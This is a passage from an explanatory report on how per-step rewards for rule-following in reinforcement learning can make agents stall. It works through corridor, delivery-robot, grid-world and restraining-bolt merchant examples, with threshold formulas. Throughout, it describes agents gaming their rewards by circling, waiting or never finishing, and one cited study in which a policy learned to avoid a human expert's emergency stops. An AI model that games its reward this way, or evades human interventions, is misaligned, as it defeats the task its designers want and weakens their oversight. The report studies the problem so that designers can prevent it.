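# Rewards for rule-following and the incentive to prolong episodes

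## Episodes, rewards and rules: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. A human designer chooses how the number is calculated. For example, a delivery robot might have to carry a parcel across a town. Its designer wants it to deliver the parcel and obey the traffic rules, so the robot gets one point for each second in which it breaks no rule and 200 points when it hands over the parcel. The run ends at the handover, and the robot earns no more points.

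A robot earns one point for each second of lawful driving and 200 points for the handover at the address. If it drives straight there in five minutes, it collects 500 points. If it first circles the block for ten minutes, stopping at every red light, it collects 1,100. It gains from the delay without malfunctioning or breaking a rule, because only the handover stops it from earning more points. If later points count for less than earlier ones, delaying the 200 points also reduces their value, and a break-even formula then shows whether delay or prompt delivery is worth more. A designer who doesn't do this calculation can easily set rewards that favor delay.

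In this report, stalling means delaying or avoiding completion because the reward makes delay worth more. Some papers call it procrastination. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, rewarded simulated agents for keeping rules and saw them extend their runs to gather more of the reward, until they got stuck in cycles. Rewards for things other than rule-following can also cause stalling. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had language models write reward functions for small grid-world games, and they warn that any bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending. A bonus given only once cannot accumulate in this way, though it can still change which route is best.

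### The robot's problem in the usual vocabulary

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed, the colour of the light ahead, and whether the parcel is still on board. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as brake, turn left or release the parcel. A policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. For example, "at a red light, brake" is part of a policy. The reward is the number the robot receives after each step, here 1 for a lawful second, 0 for an unlawful one and 200 for the handover.

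The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. A policy can be optimal without being desirable. For example, circling is optimal if the circling robot has the higher return.

Most work gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, the return from now on is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.99 per second, a point one minute away counts for about 0.55 of a point now; at γ = 0.999 it counts for about 0.94. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes two roles for γ. It keeps the return finite even when the interaction never ends, and it can express the assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at every step. On the second reading, training at 0.99 amounts to assuming that the robot has about 100 seconds left on average, however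 long it has already driven. The closer γ is to 1, the more a long run of single points is worth relative to the lump sum.

An episode is one run of the robot, from leaving the depot until something ends the run. Termination is an ending that is part of the task, such as when the robot delivers the parcel or a truck destroys it. Truncation is an ending imposed by a time limit when the task could have continued, such as when an engineer resets the simulator after twenty minutes with the robot still on the road. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface between agents and simulated environments, and explains why the two endings need separate signals. The learning algorithm sets the value of everything after a termination to zero, but after a truncation it estimates the reward the agent would have gone on to receive. The paper gives the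 example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car can cross the line on a course that would make it crash a moment later, because nothing beyond the line counts. Treating the finish as a truncation instead favours driving that could continue.

Some time limits are part of the task all the same. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate limits of this sort from those that engineers use only to vary the training experience. If the robot's shift really ends at noon, the remaining time belongs in its state, because the best action at 11:58 may differ from the best action at nine. (A robot with a clock can also circle until the last moment and then deliver, which collects nearly everything on offer.)

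Theorists picture termination as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where its reward is always 0. The robot earns 1 point per second on the street and 0 after delivery, so by delivering it gives up those points in exchange for the lump-sum reward. If the designer had instead subtracted 1 point for every second on the street, moving to 0 would be an improvement, and the robot would have an incentive to deliver quickly.

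*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that ending an episode can strongly affect what a policy learns. In one experiment, a human expert could halt the agent with an emergency stop, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent's policy with the added reward fixed at zero, so halts carried no explicit penalty. When they treated each halt as a termination, the policy still learned to avoid halts, and its success rate collapsed. Halting acted as a penalty because it cut off any reward the policy could still have collected. The researchers addressed this by recording halts as truncations. The delivery robot loses further reward in the same way when it reaches its goal, because that ends the episode.

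### What a norm is

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do. "Stop at the crossing" is an obligation, and "keep out of the bus lane" is a prohibition, which logicians treat as an obligation not to do something. In the reinforcement learning work considered here, a permission serves as an exception, such as allowing a robot to enter the bus lane to let an ambulance through. Most norms are conditional. For example, the duty to stop at the crossing may apply only when a pedestrian is waiting. Some norms also have a deadline. The robot may have to keep to walking pace until it leaves a school zone (a maintenance obligation), or deliver a medicine at least once before noon (an achievement obligation).

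Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan stress in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that norms define ideal behaviour, which may differ from actual behaviour. An agent can break a norm, and further norms may then apply. Robohub's introductory article on that work, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), gives a driving example. A vehicle must keep ten metres from the vehicles ahead and behind. If the one behind comes closer than that, the vehicle should slow down to open more space in front. The second rule, which applies only once the first has been broken, is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. Attaching a separate number to each rule handles such cases fairly naturally, which is one attraction of using rewards for norms.

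Turning a norm into a number loses some of its meaning, though. The robot gets its point for not breaking the crossing rule even on an empty street, where the rule requires nothing of it. A fifteen-minute trip without a violation is no more lawful than a five-minute one, but it earns three times the points.

### Guiding learning and changing the goal

Designers add rewards to a task for two purposes, and the term "reward shaping" covers both. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) defines it as changing the reward signal "to either guide learning or alter behaviour".

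Suppose the lump sum were the only reward and an untrained robot almost never found the right address by chance. The designer might add a small bonus for each street that brings the robot nearer. The goal is still delivery, and the bonus is meant only to speed up training. The designer would be content if a fully trained robot behaved exactly as it would have without the bonus.

The designer also adds the traffic points to change which policy is best. With a discounted lump sum as the only reward, the best policy runs red lights wherever that saves time at little risk of a crash. If the fully trained robot still behaves this way with the points added, they have failed.

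Compliance rewards are usually of this second kind. Li and Shi (2026) train language-model agents for work such as phone calls and support tickets. In *RLVP*, they describe rules like "do not call outside business hours" as outcome-neutral, meaning that the task can succeed whether or not the agent keeps them. Breaking these rules often raises the apparent success rate, and a reward for success alone cannot teach them. Some rules are exceptions. If breaking a rule would wreck the robot, the agent would already lose the reward for the delivery, and a point for caution only helps it learn the rule faster.

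Potential-based shaping rewards progress in a way that provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. That guarantee is useful for a bonus for getting nearer to the goal, but not for a reward meant to enforce a rule. If running red lights was already optimal, potential-based shaping cannot make a robot stop at them.

People who design rewards often mix hints about how to behave with the reward for what they want achieved. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and found 13 that clearly rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre or not changing lanes, along with results. Of the eight it examined closely, none explicitly separated these hints from the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The paper warns that a hint can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach,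 and that the designer sees only the faster learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a case close to stalling, in which a bonus for keeping near the lane centre, combined with safety rewards, may leave a car persistently following others at low speed.

Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes instead of the means to them, and they list obeying the law among the things a driving reward may have to measure. So it makes sense for the delivery robot's reward to take account of the traffic rules. The problem is that the robot is rewarded for each second it follows them.

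### Why pay for compliance at all

The obvious alternative is to subtract points for violations and pay nothing for lawful driving. Designers have had reasons to hesitate.

One reason to give rewards during an episode is to provide feedback. A robot rewarded only when it reaches the door may drive about for thousands of episodes without learning anything. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) reports that an agent learning a task governed by norms failed to settle on a working policy in almost all trials when it had no intermediate feedback, even after four million episodes. Rewards tied to individual norms improved the results markedly, even though the task now included norms about timing, which made it harder.

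The other reason is that an untrained robot breaks rules whatever it tries, so under heavy penalties the best policy it has found so far may be to stand at the kerb. The four-legged robot in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could learn to ignore the reward for walking at the commanded speed and stand still, because standing still kept several of the penalties low. The researchers avoided this by starting the penalties at zero and raising them slowly. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar schedule for collision penalties in driving, but they reject the idea that this risk justifies a permanently lenient penalty.

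Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) isolated the effect in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agent had to discover an invisible path across a grid by trying squares, and each wrong square sent it back. They then deducted 1/128 of a point for every wrong step. An agent that knows the path never loses these points, so the optimal policy stayed the same. Yet success rates fell from between 6% and 20% without the penalty to zero with it, for all six types of network they tried. The agents kept to squares that carried no penalty until time ran out. A matched penalty caused no collapse in a second environment, where the agent had no such place to wait. Penalties therefore look most dangerous where an agent can wait without being penalized, as a delivery robot nearly always can.

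Li and Shi saw the same thing in language-model agents. Training on penalties with no reward for the outcome drove success to zero in every run. With the outcome reward in place, pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant act made learning faster and steadier than using penalties without credits. The agent earns this credit for a particular act, such as completing a required check before a call, rather than for every second in which nothing goes wrong.

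Frequent rewards don't necessarily help, either. Malegaonkar and colleagues also tried a tiny reward for stepping back onto squares the agent already knew. Collecting it forever would be worth only about 0.16 of a point, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, so finishing was still optimal. Even so, the success rates of the five networks with memory dropped from 14–20% to 2–7%.

Anyone designing or judging a compliance reward therefore needs to work out whether stalling earns more reward than finishing. Even if it doesn't, the trained agent may still fail to finish. If stalling does earn more, the choice of remedy depends on what the compliance rewards were for, because a designer who needed early feedback can give up different things from one who needed the robot to stop at red lights. Stalling can also go unnoticed during training, because engineers usually watch the return, which rises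 as a robot learns to circle the block. Only a separate count of deliveries would show that the parcels are still on board.

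## Calculating whether stalling pays

Suppose an agent is in a corridor, ten steps from a door. It earns a compliance reward of c for each step it spends in the corridor without breaking a rule. Going through the door earns a completion reward of R and ends the episode. The agent can walk straight to the door or pace up and down first, and the designer needs to know how large c can get before pacing earns more than leaving.

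Suppose the agent has reached the door. Leaving now earns R. Waiting one step and then leaving earns c + γR, because the delay shrinks the weight of the completion reward. So waiting adds c and costs (1 − γ)R, and it pays when

c > (1 − γ)R.

After waiting one step, the agent is at the same door with the same choice between waiting and leaving. If waiting was better than leaving the first time, it still is, so the best policy is never to leave.

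Adding up the bonuses gives the return for any finishing time. An agent that finishes at step n has collected c on each of the n steps before, which sums to c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and the completion reward adds γⁿR. Rearranging gives

return = c/(1 − γ) + γⁿ(R − c/(1 − γ)).

The term c/(1 − γ) is what the agent would earn by pacing for ever, and the bracket is the completion reward minus that amount. If the bracket is positive, the agent earns most by finishing as early as possible. If it is negative, every step of delay raises the return. With R = 100 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is c = 1:

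| Bonus per step (c) | Finish at step 10 | Never finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 109.6 | 200 |

In this corridor example, the returns from finishing are not enough to show whether stalling pays. Finishing at step 10 earns more at c = 2 than at c = 0.5, but at c = 2 it means giving up 90 points.

On one side of the formula's threshold, an earlier finish always beats a later one, and on the other side the order reverses. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) derives the same formula for tasks with a constant reward, with an adjustable value for the terminal state in place of R. The paper recommends lowering that value when rewards are positive, so that the agent stays away from the terminal state. This is sensible when the aim is to last longer, as in keeping a pole balanced, but with a compliance reward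 it would produce stalling.

*SCoCaT* (2026), on spacecraft docking, proves that hovering near the target beats docking at any discount factor in the extreme case where R is zero. The craft earns a reward for each step it hovers, while docking moves it to an absorbing state with no reward, so docking forfeits all future reward. Rewarding the craft for every step it spends at the goal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. With the paper's reward weights, hovering earns 99% as much per step as being at the goal, so reaching the goal is slightly better on reward alone. But the craft must also stay below 0.05 metres per second within half a metre of the target, and the training method enforces such limits by scaling down all later rewards after a violation, as if the episode might have ended. The speed limit applies throughout the approach, and under this method hovering is better. At γ = 0.99,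 scaling down future rewards by about 0.01% per step at the goal is enough to cancel a 1% advantage.

### How the discount factor moves the threshold

For R = 100, the threshold is 10 at γ = 0.9, 1 at 0.99, 0.1 at 0.999 and 0.01 at 0.9999. It falls towards zero as γ approaches 1, and without discounting any positive bonus makes delay the better choice. The delivery robot earns 1 point a second and 200 for the handover, so delivering and circling are equally good at γ = 0.995. With the same rewards, it does best to deliver promptly at γ = 0.99 and to circle at 0.999.

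Engineers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to how much delay matters. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with γ below 1, even when the objective includes no discounting.

Other aims favour a higher γ. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that earn 1 for satisfying a goal and 0 otherwise. If success ends the episode, discounting makes the return understate the probability of success and favours early success. The paper shows that a γ of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the error below ξ in episodes of up to H steps. For an error of 0.05 over 200 steps, that is about 0.99974. With that γ, the threshold in the corridor example would be about 0.026, so a bonus of 0.03 points per step would keep the agent from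 the door.

The same paper proves that discounting doesn't favour early success if every episode runs for a fixed number of steps and the reward arrives on the last one. If a designer rewards completion this way but stops the compliance reward on completion, an agent that finishes early gains nothing and loses c for each remaining step, so any positive c creates an incentive to delay.

The length of a step matters too, because γ and c both apply per step. Suppose an engineer has the delivery robot make ten decisions a second instead of one. To keep the discount over one second unchanged, the engineer raises γ from 0.99 to about 0.999, but leaves the bonus at 1 per step. The threshold falls from 2 to 0.2, and the robot now gains by circling. Readers need the termination conditions, the discount factor and the duration of a time step to calculate the threshold, and Knox and colleagues treat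 the omission of any of these from a publication as a warning sign.

### Finishing at the last moment

Without discounting, pacing forever would earn an infinite return, so suppose the corridor episode stops after H steps. Finishing at step n earns cn + R, which grows with n for any positive c, so the agent does best to finish at step H, the last step at which it can collect R. With H = 200, R = 100 and c = 0.5, it earns 105 by finishing at step 10 and 200 by finishing at step 200. With discounting and a time limit, finishing at the last moment also beats finishing early or not finishing at all when c is above the threshold.

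An agent needs a clock to time its finish. Without one, an agent that follows a fixed rule must do the same thing each time it is at the door. In the corridor, it can leave on first arrival for a total reward of 105, or never leave for cH = 100, so it leaves. If c rises to 0.6, these totals become 106 and 120, so it never leaves. Hiding the clock can therefore cause an agent that would have finished late to never finish. How the training code handles the time limit can also change the outcome.

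A late attempt to finish may also fail. Suppose the door jams with probability p at step 200, and the agent then gets no completion reward. With c = 0.5, its expected return is 100 + (1 − p) × 100 if it waits and 105 if it goes straight to the door, so waiting is better for the agent as long as p is below 0.95. At p = 0.2, waiting raises the agent's expected return from 105 to 180, while the designer loses one task in five and waits twenty times as long for the rest. In general, a delay of d steps raises the agent's expected return whenever cd exceeds pR. The designer gains nothing in return for the extra reward cd, because the agent follows the rules whether or not it delays.

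The risk of failure may instead build up while the agent waits. If each step has a probability h of a breakdown that prevents completion, one more step of waiting adds c and loses hR in expectation. An undiscounted agent then waits whenever c > hR. This is the earlier threshold with h in place of 1 − γ, which is consistent with interpreting discounting as a chance that the interaction ends. At h = 0.001, the corridor's threshold is 0.1. An agent that receives 0.5 per step would wait the extra 190 steps, and about 17% of its tasks would fail as a result.

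Stalling becomes more attractive if trying to finish carries the same risk whenever the agent does it. When an attempt succeeds with probability q and a failure ends the episode with nothing, the completion reward has an expected value of qR, and the discounted threshold falls to (1 − γ)qR. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and also earns rewards for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. Parr suggests that scaling the two rewards carefully could fix this, but calls it tricky in practice.

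### Costs per step and constant shifts

Many designers also penalize the agent for using time or energy. If each step before completion carries a penalty of k, then c − k replaces c throughout the formula. A bonus of 2 with a penalty of 1.5 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.5, and in the corridor example the agent goes straight to the door. If the net reward is negative, finishing promptly is best even without discounting, but a net reward of exactly zero is not enough. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot in a maze that gets 1 for escaping and 0 on every other step, without discounting. The robot shows no improvement because the reward gives it no incentive to escape sooner, since every escape earns the same total however long it takes.

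A penalty discourages stalling only if it applies where the agent waits. A penalty for using fuel doesn't affect a robot parked lawfully at the kerb, which still collects its full point every second. So c in the formula should be the highest average net reward available from any loop or waiting place. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, includes an exercise with one such place. In a grid of nine squares, the exit gives a reward of 10, one corner gives r, and every other square gives −1, with γ = 0.99. Stalling is therefore better than exiting if it averages more than 0.1 per step. At r = 3, an agent that keeps pushing into the corner averages about 2.5 per step, even though it sometimes slips out, so it should never take the exit.

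Since only the net reward counts, adding the same positive constant b to every reward works like a bonus for each step. In a task that never ends, this adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their order stays the same. In a task that can end, an episode of n steps gains b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is larger for longer episodes. The absorbing state after termination still gives a reward of 0, so the constant raises the value of continuing but not the value of having finished. For example, a designer might start with 0 for a lawful second and −1 for an unlawful one, then add 1 to both to avoid negative numbers. The gap between lawful and unlawful driving is the same, but the robot now gets 1 for every lawful second of delay.

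The learning algorithm can also shift rewards by a constant. Some algorithms subtract the average reward from each reward because this can speed up learning. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, point out that this can change the best policy in tasks that end. If the constant is large enough, subtracting it makes it best to finish as fast as possible, and adding it makes it best to avoid finishing. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, find that an earlier analysis of constant shifts overlooked this problem by making no exception for terminal states.

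De Asis and colleagues correct the shift at the end of the episode by subtracting b on each ordinary step and b/(1 − γ) on the step that ends it. The discounted subtractions add up to b/(1 − γ) for an episode of any length, so the order of policies doesn't change. For a bonus, the designer would add these amounts instead. In the corridor example with c = 2, the reward at the door would be 300 instead of 100. The return becomes 200 + 100γⁿ, and the earliest finish is best again. But the designer has to add the extra 200 to every termination, including a crash, and the amount grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

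### The 4×3 grid world

In the corridor the best policy jumps from finishing at once to never finishing. A well-known example in *Making Complex Decisions* has more than one exit, and the best policy changes in several stages. The agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. Two neighbouring squares on the right-hand edge are exits, worth +1 and −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise, so walking past the −1 exit is risky. Every other square pays the same reward, and there is no discounting. The textbook and a set of course notes, Gao's *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021), give the best policy for several values of that reward:

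| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, usually even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of falling into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round to +1 from most of the risky squares |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if this means bumping into walls many times |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

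The textbook mentions six more policies that are best in other ranges. The best policy changes for the last time at a reward of zero, as the corridor formula predicts, because (1 − γ)R is zero when γ = 1. Once the reward is positive, the agent's choice of move matters only in the three squares beside the exits, where it must move directly away from the exit so that a sideways slip can't carry it in.

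An exercise in the same chapter involves finding all the thresholds, and its hint is useful well beyond this grid. The value of any fixed policy is a straight line when plotted against the per-step reward. The slope is the policy's expected number of steps, and the height at zero is its expected exit reward. The best policy is the one with the highest line, and the thresholds are the points where the highest line changes. Slower policies have steeper lines, so raising the per-step reward can only move the best policy towards longer episodes.

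The corridor example has one line for each finishing time, and discounting makes later steps add less to the slope. All the lines cross at the same point, c = (1 − γ)R, so the best policy changes all at once. In the grid world, the policies also differ in how often they end at −1, so their lines cross at different points.

Small differences in how rewards are counted change the results slightly. Hahsler, in *MDP*, programs the same grid world but attaches rewards to moves instead of squares. The starting square is then worth 0.745 instead of the textbook's 0.705, because the agent incurs the 0.04 penalty one fewer time. In the corridor example, if the finishing step earned the bonus c as well as R, the threshold would rise from 1 to about 1.01, which matters only to a designer working very close to the threshold.

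### Comparing the alternatives

Real tasks rarely have just one bonus and one door, but the same comparison works. The designer lists the ways an agent could finish, including bad endings and ones that break rules, as well as the loops it could repeat and the places where it could wait. For each one, the designer adds up the discounted rewards, using the γ, step length and time limit of the actual training run, then checks whether the behaviour with the highest return is the one they want.

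Two checks from Knox and colleagues apply here. The first takes pairs of runs that people agree on how to rank and tests whether the reward ranks them the same way. The second finds the risk at which the reward makes two options equal and compares it with the risk people would accept. The undiscounted corridor agent fails the second check badly, since it would accept up to a 95% chance of failure in order to wait.

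For the delivery robot, with no time limit, the comparison looks like this:

| Behaviour | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive lawfully, deliver after 5 minutes | 104.9 | 407 |
| Break rules for 30 seconds halfway, deliver after 4 minutes | 99.9 | 344 |
| Circle for 10 minutes, deliver after 15 | 100.0 | 675 |
| Circle lawfully for ever | 100 | 1,000 |
| Park lawfully for ever | 100 | 1,000 |

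At γ = 0.99, the trip the designer wants has the highest return, but only by about 5%. The robot is 300 steps from the address, so discounting removes 95% of the handover's value. A learning algorithm has to detect this small advantage in noisy returns, and Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents often failed to finish even when finishing was worth several times more than stalling. At γ = 0.999, the same trip earns less than half as much as parking. A fuel charge would make parking better than circling, but it wouldn't get any parcels delivered.

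The lawful five-minute trip scores higher than the faster unlawful one in both columns, so the points do reward the robot for obeying the traffic rules. A designer who compared only those two rows would approve the reward.

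## Conditional rules that pay when nothing is at stake

The delivery robot earned its point on an empty street because its designer chose to reward every second without a violation. A reward can have this defect even when the designer states each rule precisely in formal logic. The best-documented case is a method called the restraining bolt.

### How a restraining bolt works

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) presents a reinforcement learning method named after the devices that owners fit to droids in Star Wars to limit what they do. The agent has a reward for its own task, and someone else adds a "bolt" that gives further rewards for behaviour they want. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot's own sensors detect where the people and the trays are. The bolt has separate information about each guest's identity, age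 and what they have already received, so the host can require exactly one drink and one snack per guest, and no alcohol for minors.

The host starts by writing the rule as a formula about a finite history, which is a list of the facts that held at each step. The language is called linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. It combines simple statements, such as "at a tree", using a few symbols:

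| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬a | a does not hold |
| a ∧ b | both a and b hold |
| a ∨ b | at least one of a and b holds |
| a → b | if a holds, so does b |
| ○a | a holds at the next step |
| ◇a | a holds now or at some later step |
| □a | a holds now and at every later step |
| a U b | b holds at some point, and a holds at every step until then |
| a R b | b holds up to and including the step where a first holds, or to the end if a never does |

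A rule with a trigger usually has the form □(β → α), which means that whenever the trigger β holds, α must hold too. For example, a ban on cutting wood is □(at tree → ¬extract). The original bolt's formulas described only situations. Neufeld and colleagues, who applied the method to norms in 2024, also let formulas include the agent's actions, because many norms forbid a particular act.

Next, a program translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The automaton reads the history one step at a time, and it is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far makes the formula true. The automaton for the wood ban needs only two states. It starts in the accepting state and moves permanently to the non-accepting one if the agent extracts wood from a tree, because nothing the agent does later can undo the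 violation. An automaton for "eventually reach the market" starts in a non-accepting state and moves to an accepting one when the agent arrives.

The third step combines the automaton with the environment. The party robot needs this because its own sensors can't detect whether the guest in front of it has already had a drink. Each state of the combined system, called the product, pairs an environment state with an automaton state. An environment with 1,000 states and a two-state automaton has up to 2,000 combined states, or about a million with ten such automata. In the product, the reward no longer depends on earlier history, so the agent can use standard learning algorithms. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original problem. The robot sees only the automaton's state, so it can learn not to give alcohol to minors without being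 able to recognise anyone's age.

Finally, the host attaches a reward r to the formula. After each step, the agent receives its usual task reward, plus r if the automaton is in an accepting state. With several formulas, it receives the reward for each formula whose automaton is in an accepting state.

### True by default

An if–then formula is false only when its first part holds and its second part doesn't. "If at a tree, do not extract" is therefore true everywhere except at a tree, including on a road, at a rock and in a market. Neufeld and colleagues likewise prove that if the trigger never holds, the automaton is in an accepting state after every step. The agent earns r on each of those steps, even though the rule required nothing of it.

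This flaw caused the endless cycles they saw in their experiments. They mention the cycles in a single sentence and don't report their frequency, so a worked example in the same paper is stronger evidence. The problem led them to develop the normative restraining bolt, which penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance.

A robot on an empty street hasn't broken the crossing rule, and a program that checked its record at the end of the trip would correctly find no violation. The incentive to stall comes from rewarding the robot after every step for not having broken the rule.

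Rules with deadlines have the same problem. In the paper, an achievement obligation, such as the duty to deliver a medicine before noon, has the form □(β → α R ¬δ), where δ is the deadline. The part after the arrow means that noon doesn't arrive before the delivery. That is true all morning, even if the robot never sets off, so the robot earns r for every second before noon in which it hasn't done its duty, and loses the reward only at noon.

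Adding rules makes stalling more attractive because their rewards add up. In the corridor example at γ = 0.99, one rule worth 0.2 per step is well below the threshold of 1, so a designer who tests each rule separately would find no problem. Ten such rules together give 2 per step, which keeps the agent from the door even if none of their triggers ever occurs in the corridor.

### The merchant and the tree

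The worked example comes from a game called Travelling Merchant. The merchant crosses a map from its home to a market, collecting wood from trees and ore from rocks. Bandits attack it in dangerous areas, where it can fight, give up its goods or try to escape. For simplicity, the researchers made every escape attempt fail. When they trained a merchant without any norms, it took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits.

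The calculation uses a small map with one dangerous area, one rock, one tree and the market. The merchant gets 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. A restraining bolt adds r for every step on which the wood ban holds. The merchant starts in the dangerous area, and it can fight and move, or extract and move, in a single step. Relative to the start, the reward for the ore is weighted by γ², the reward for the wood by γ⁴ and the rewards at the market by γ¹⁰.

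The paper compares three policies. The merchant can obey the wood ban and take only the ore to market. It can ignore the ban and take both resources. Or it can stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape until its damage reaches the maximum after 15 attempts, at which point it loses 50 points. Staying doesn't break the ban, so the merchant earns r for every failed attempt.

| Policy | Task rewards | Compliance rewards |
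|---|---|---|
| Obey | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | r on each of 10 steps |
| Ignore the ban | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | r on 9 of 10 steps, with none at the tree |
| Stay | −50γ¹⁵ | r on each of 15 steps |

Ignoring the ban gains the merchant 50γ⁴ for extracting the wood and 100γ¹⁰ for unloading it, and costs it rγ⁴. Dividing by γ⁴ shows that obeying is better than ignoring when

r > 50 + 100γ⁶.

At γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.14.

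By staying, the merchant gains five more compliance rewards than it would by obeying. It gives up the rewards for the ore and loses 50 points at the end. Obeying is better than staying when

r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵.

At γ = 0.9, r must be below 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions.

Putting a few values of r into the paper's formulas shows what the merchant would do instead:

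| r | Obey | Ignore the ban | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401.0 | **435.9** | 386.8 |
| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | **625.0** |
| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | **863.2** |

Ignoring the ban is the best of the three policies when r is below about 73.6, and staying is the best above that. Obeying is never the best. A designer who sees the merchant cutting wood would naturally raise the reward for compliance, but if they raise it far enough to stop the cutting, the merchant stops because it never leaves the bandits.

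The two conditions conflict. At the tree, r has to outweigh everything the merchant could gain from the wood, but the merchant also collects r on every other step, where the ban doesn't affect what it does. If r is large enough to outweigh the wood, even five extra steps among bandits are worth more than finishing the task.

### Other discount factors

The paper calculates the limits only for γ = 0.9. Using its formulas for other discount factors gives these results:

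| γ | r must be above | r must be below | Does any r work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 76.2 | 123.3 | Yes |
| 0.844 | 86.1 | 86.1 | Limits meet |
| 0.9 | 103.1 | 60.0 | No |
| 0.99 | 144.1 | 41.2 | No |
| 1 | 150 | 40 | No |

At γ = 0.8, any r between about 76.2 and 123.3 makes obeying the best of the three policies. This range shrinks to nothing as γ rises to about 0.844. The impossibility at γ = 0.9 is therefore specific to this map and discount factor, and it doesn't prove that positive compliance rewards can never work. Even within the range, obeying is only slightly better. At γ = 0.8 and r = 100, it returns 489.1, about 2% more than staying (480.6) or ignoring the ban (479.3).

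Neufeld and colleagues note that choosing a different γ might not be possible if someone has already tuned it to help the agent learn its main task. Lowering γ would make the merchant less inclined to stall by reducing the weight it gives to later rewards, but this would also change how it does its main task. From the dangerous area, the 100 points for unloading the ore are worth 34.9 at γ = 0.9, but only 10.7 at γ = 0.8. If the merchant could choose between unloading one resource after five steps and two resources after ten, it would make the longer trip at 0.9 and the shorter one at 0.8. With a market 40 steps away, unloading a resource would be worth about 1.5 points at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.8.

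### Waiting first, then obeying

The comparison leaves out a fourth option, in which the merchant fails to escape 14 times, then fights its way out, obeys the ban and delivers the ore. If failed attempts carry no penalty until the fifteenth, this is better than staying for any positive r, because the merchant collects almost all the rewards for waiting and then those for the trip as well. At γ = 0.9 and r = 110, it would earn about 1,029, compared with 863 for staying and 792 for obeying at once.

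To do this, the merchant has to know how much damage it has taken. Without that information, a merchant that follows a fixed rule is like the corridor agent without a clock. It either fights at once or never fights, so the paper's comparison is the right one in that case.

For a merchant that can count its attempts, waiting one more step before obeying pays when

r > (1 − γ)(50/γ⁸ + 100).

At γ = 0.9, this threshold is 21.6, far below the 103.14 needed to protect the tree. At γ = 0.8, it is 79.6, so the merchant obeys promptly only if r is between 76.2 and 79.6. In the rest of the earlier window, up to 123.3, it obeys the ban but first spends as long as it can with the bandits. The range for prompt obedience disappears near γ = 0.803. A designer who counted only felled trees and delivered goods would miss the delay.

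### What happens after a violation

The lower limit of 103.14 also depends on how the automaton behaves after the merchant breaks the ban. The paper's calculation takes away r only for the step on which the merchant cuts the wood. But the automaton for □(at tree → ¬extract) never returns to an accepting state after a violation. If nothing resets it, the merchant also loses r on each of the five remaining steps to the market. Obeying is then better than ignoring the ban when

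r > (50 + 100γ⁶)/(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵).

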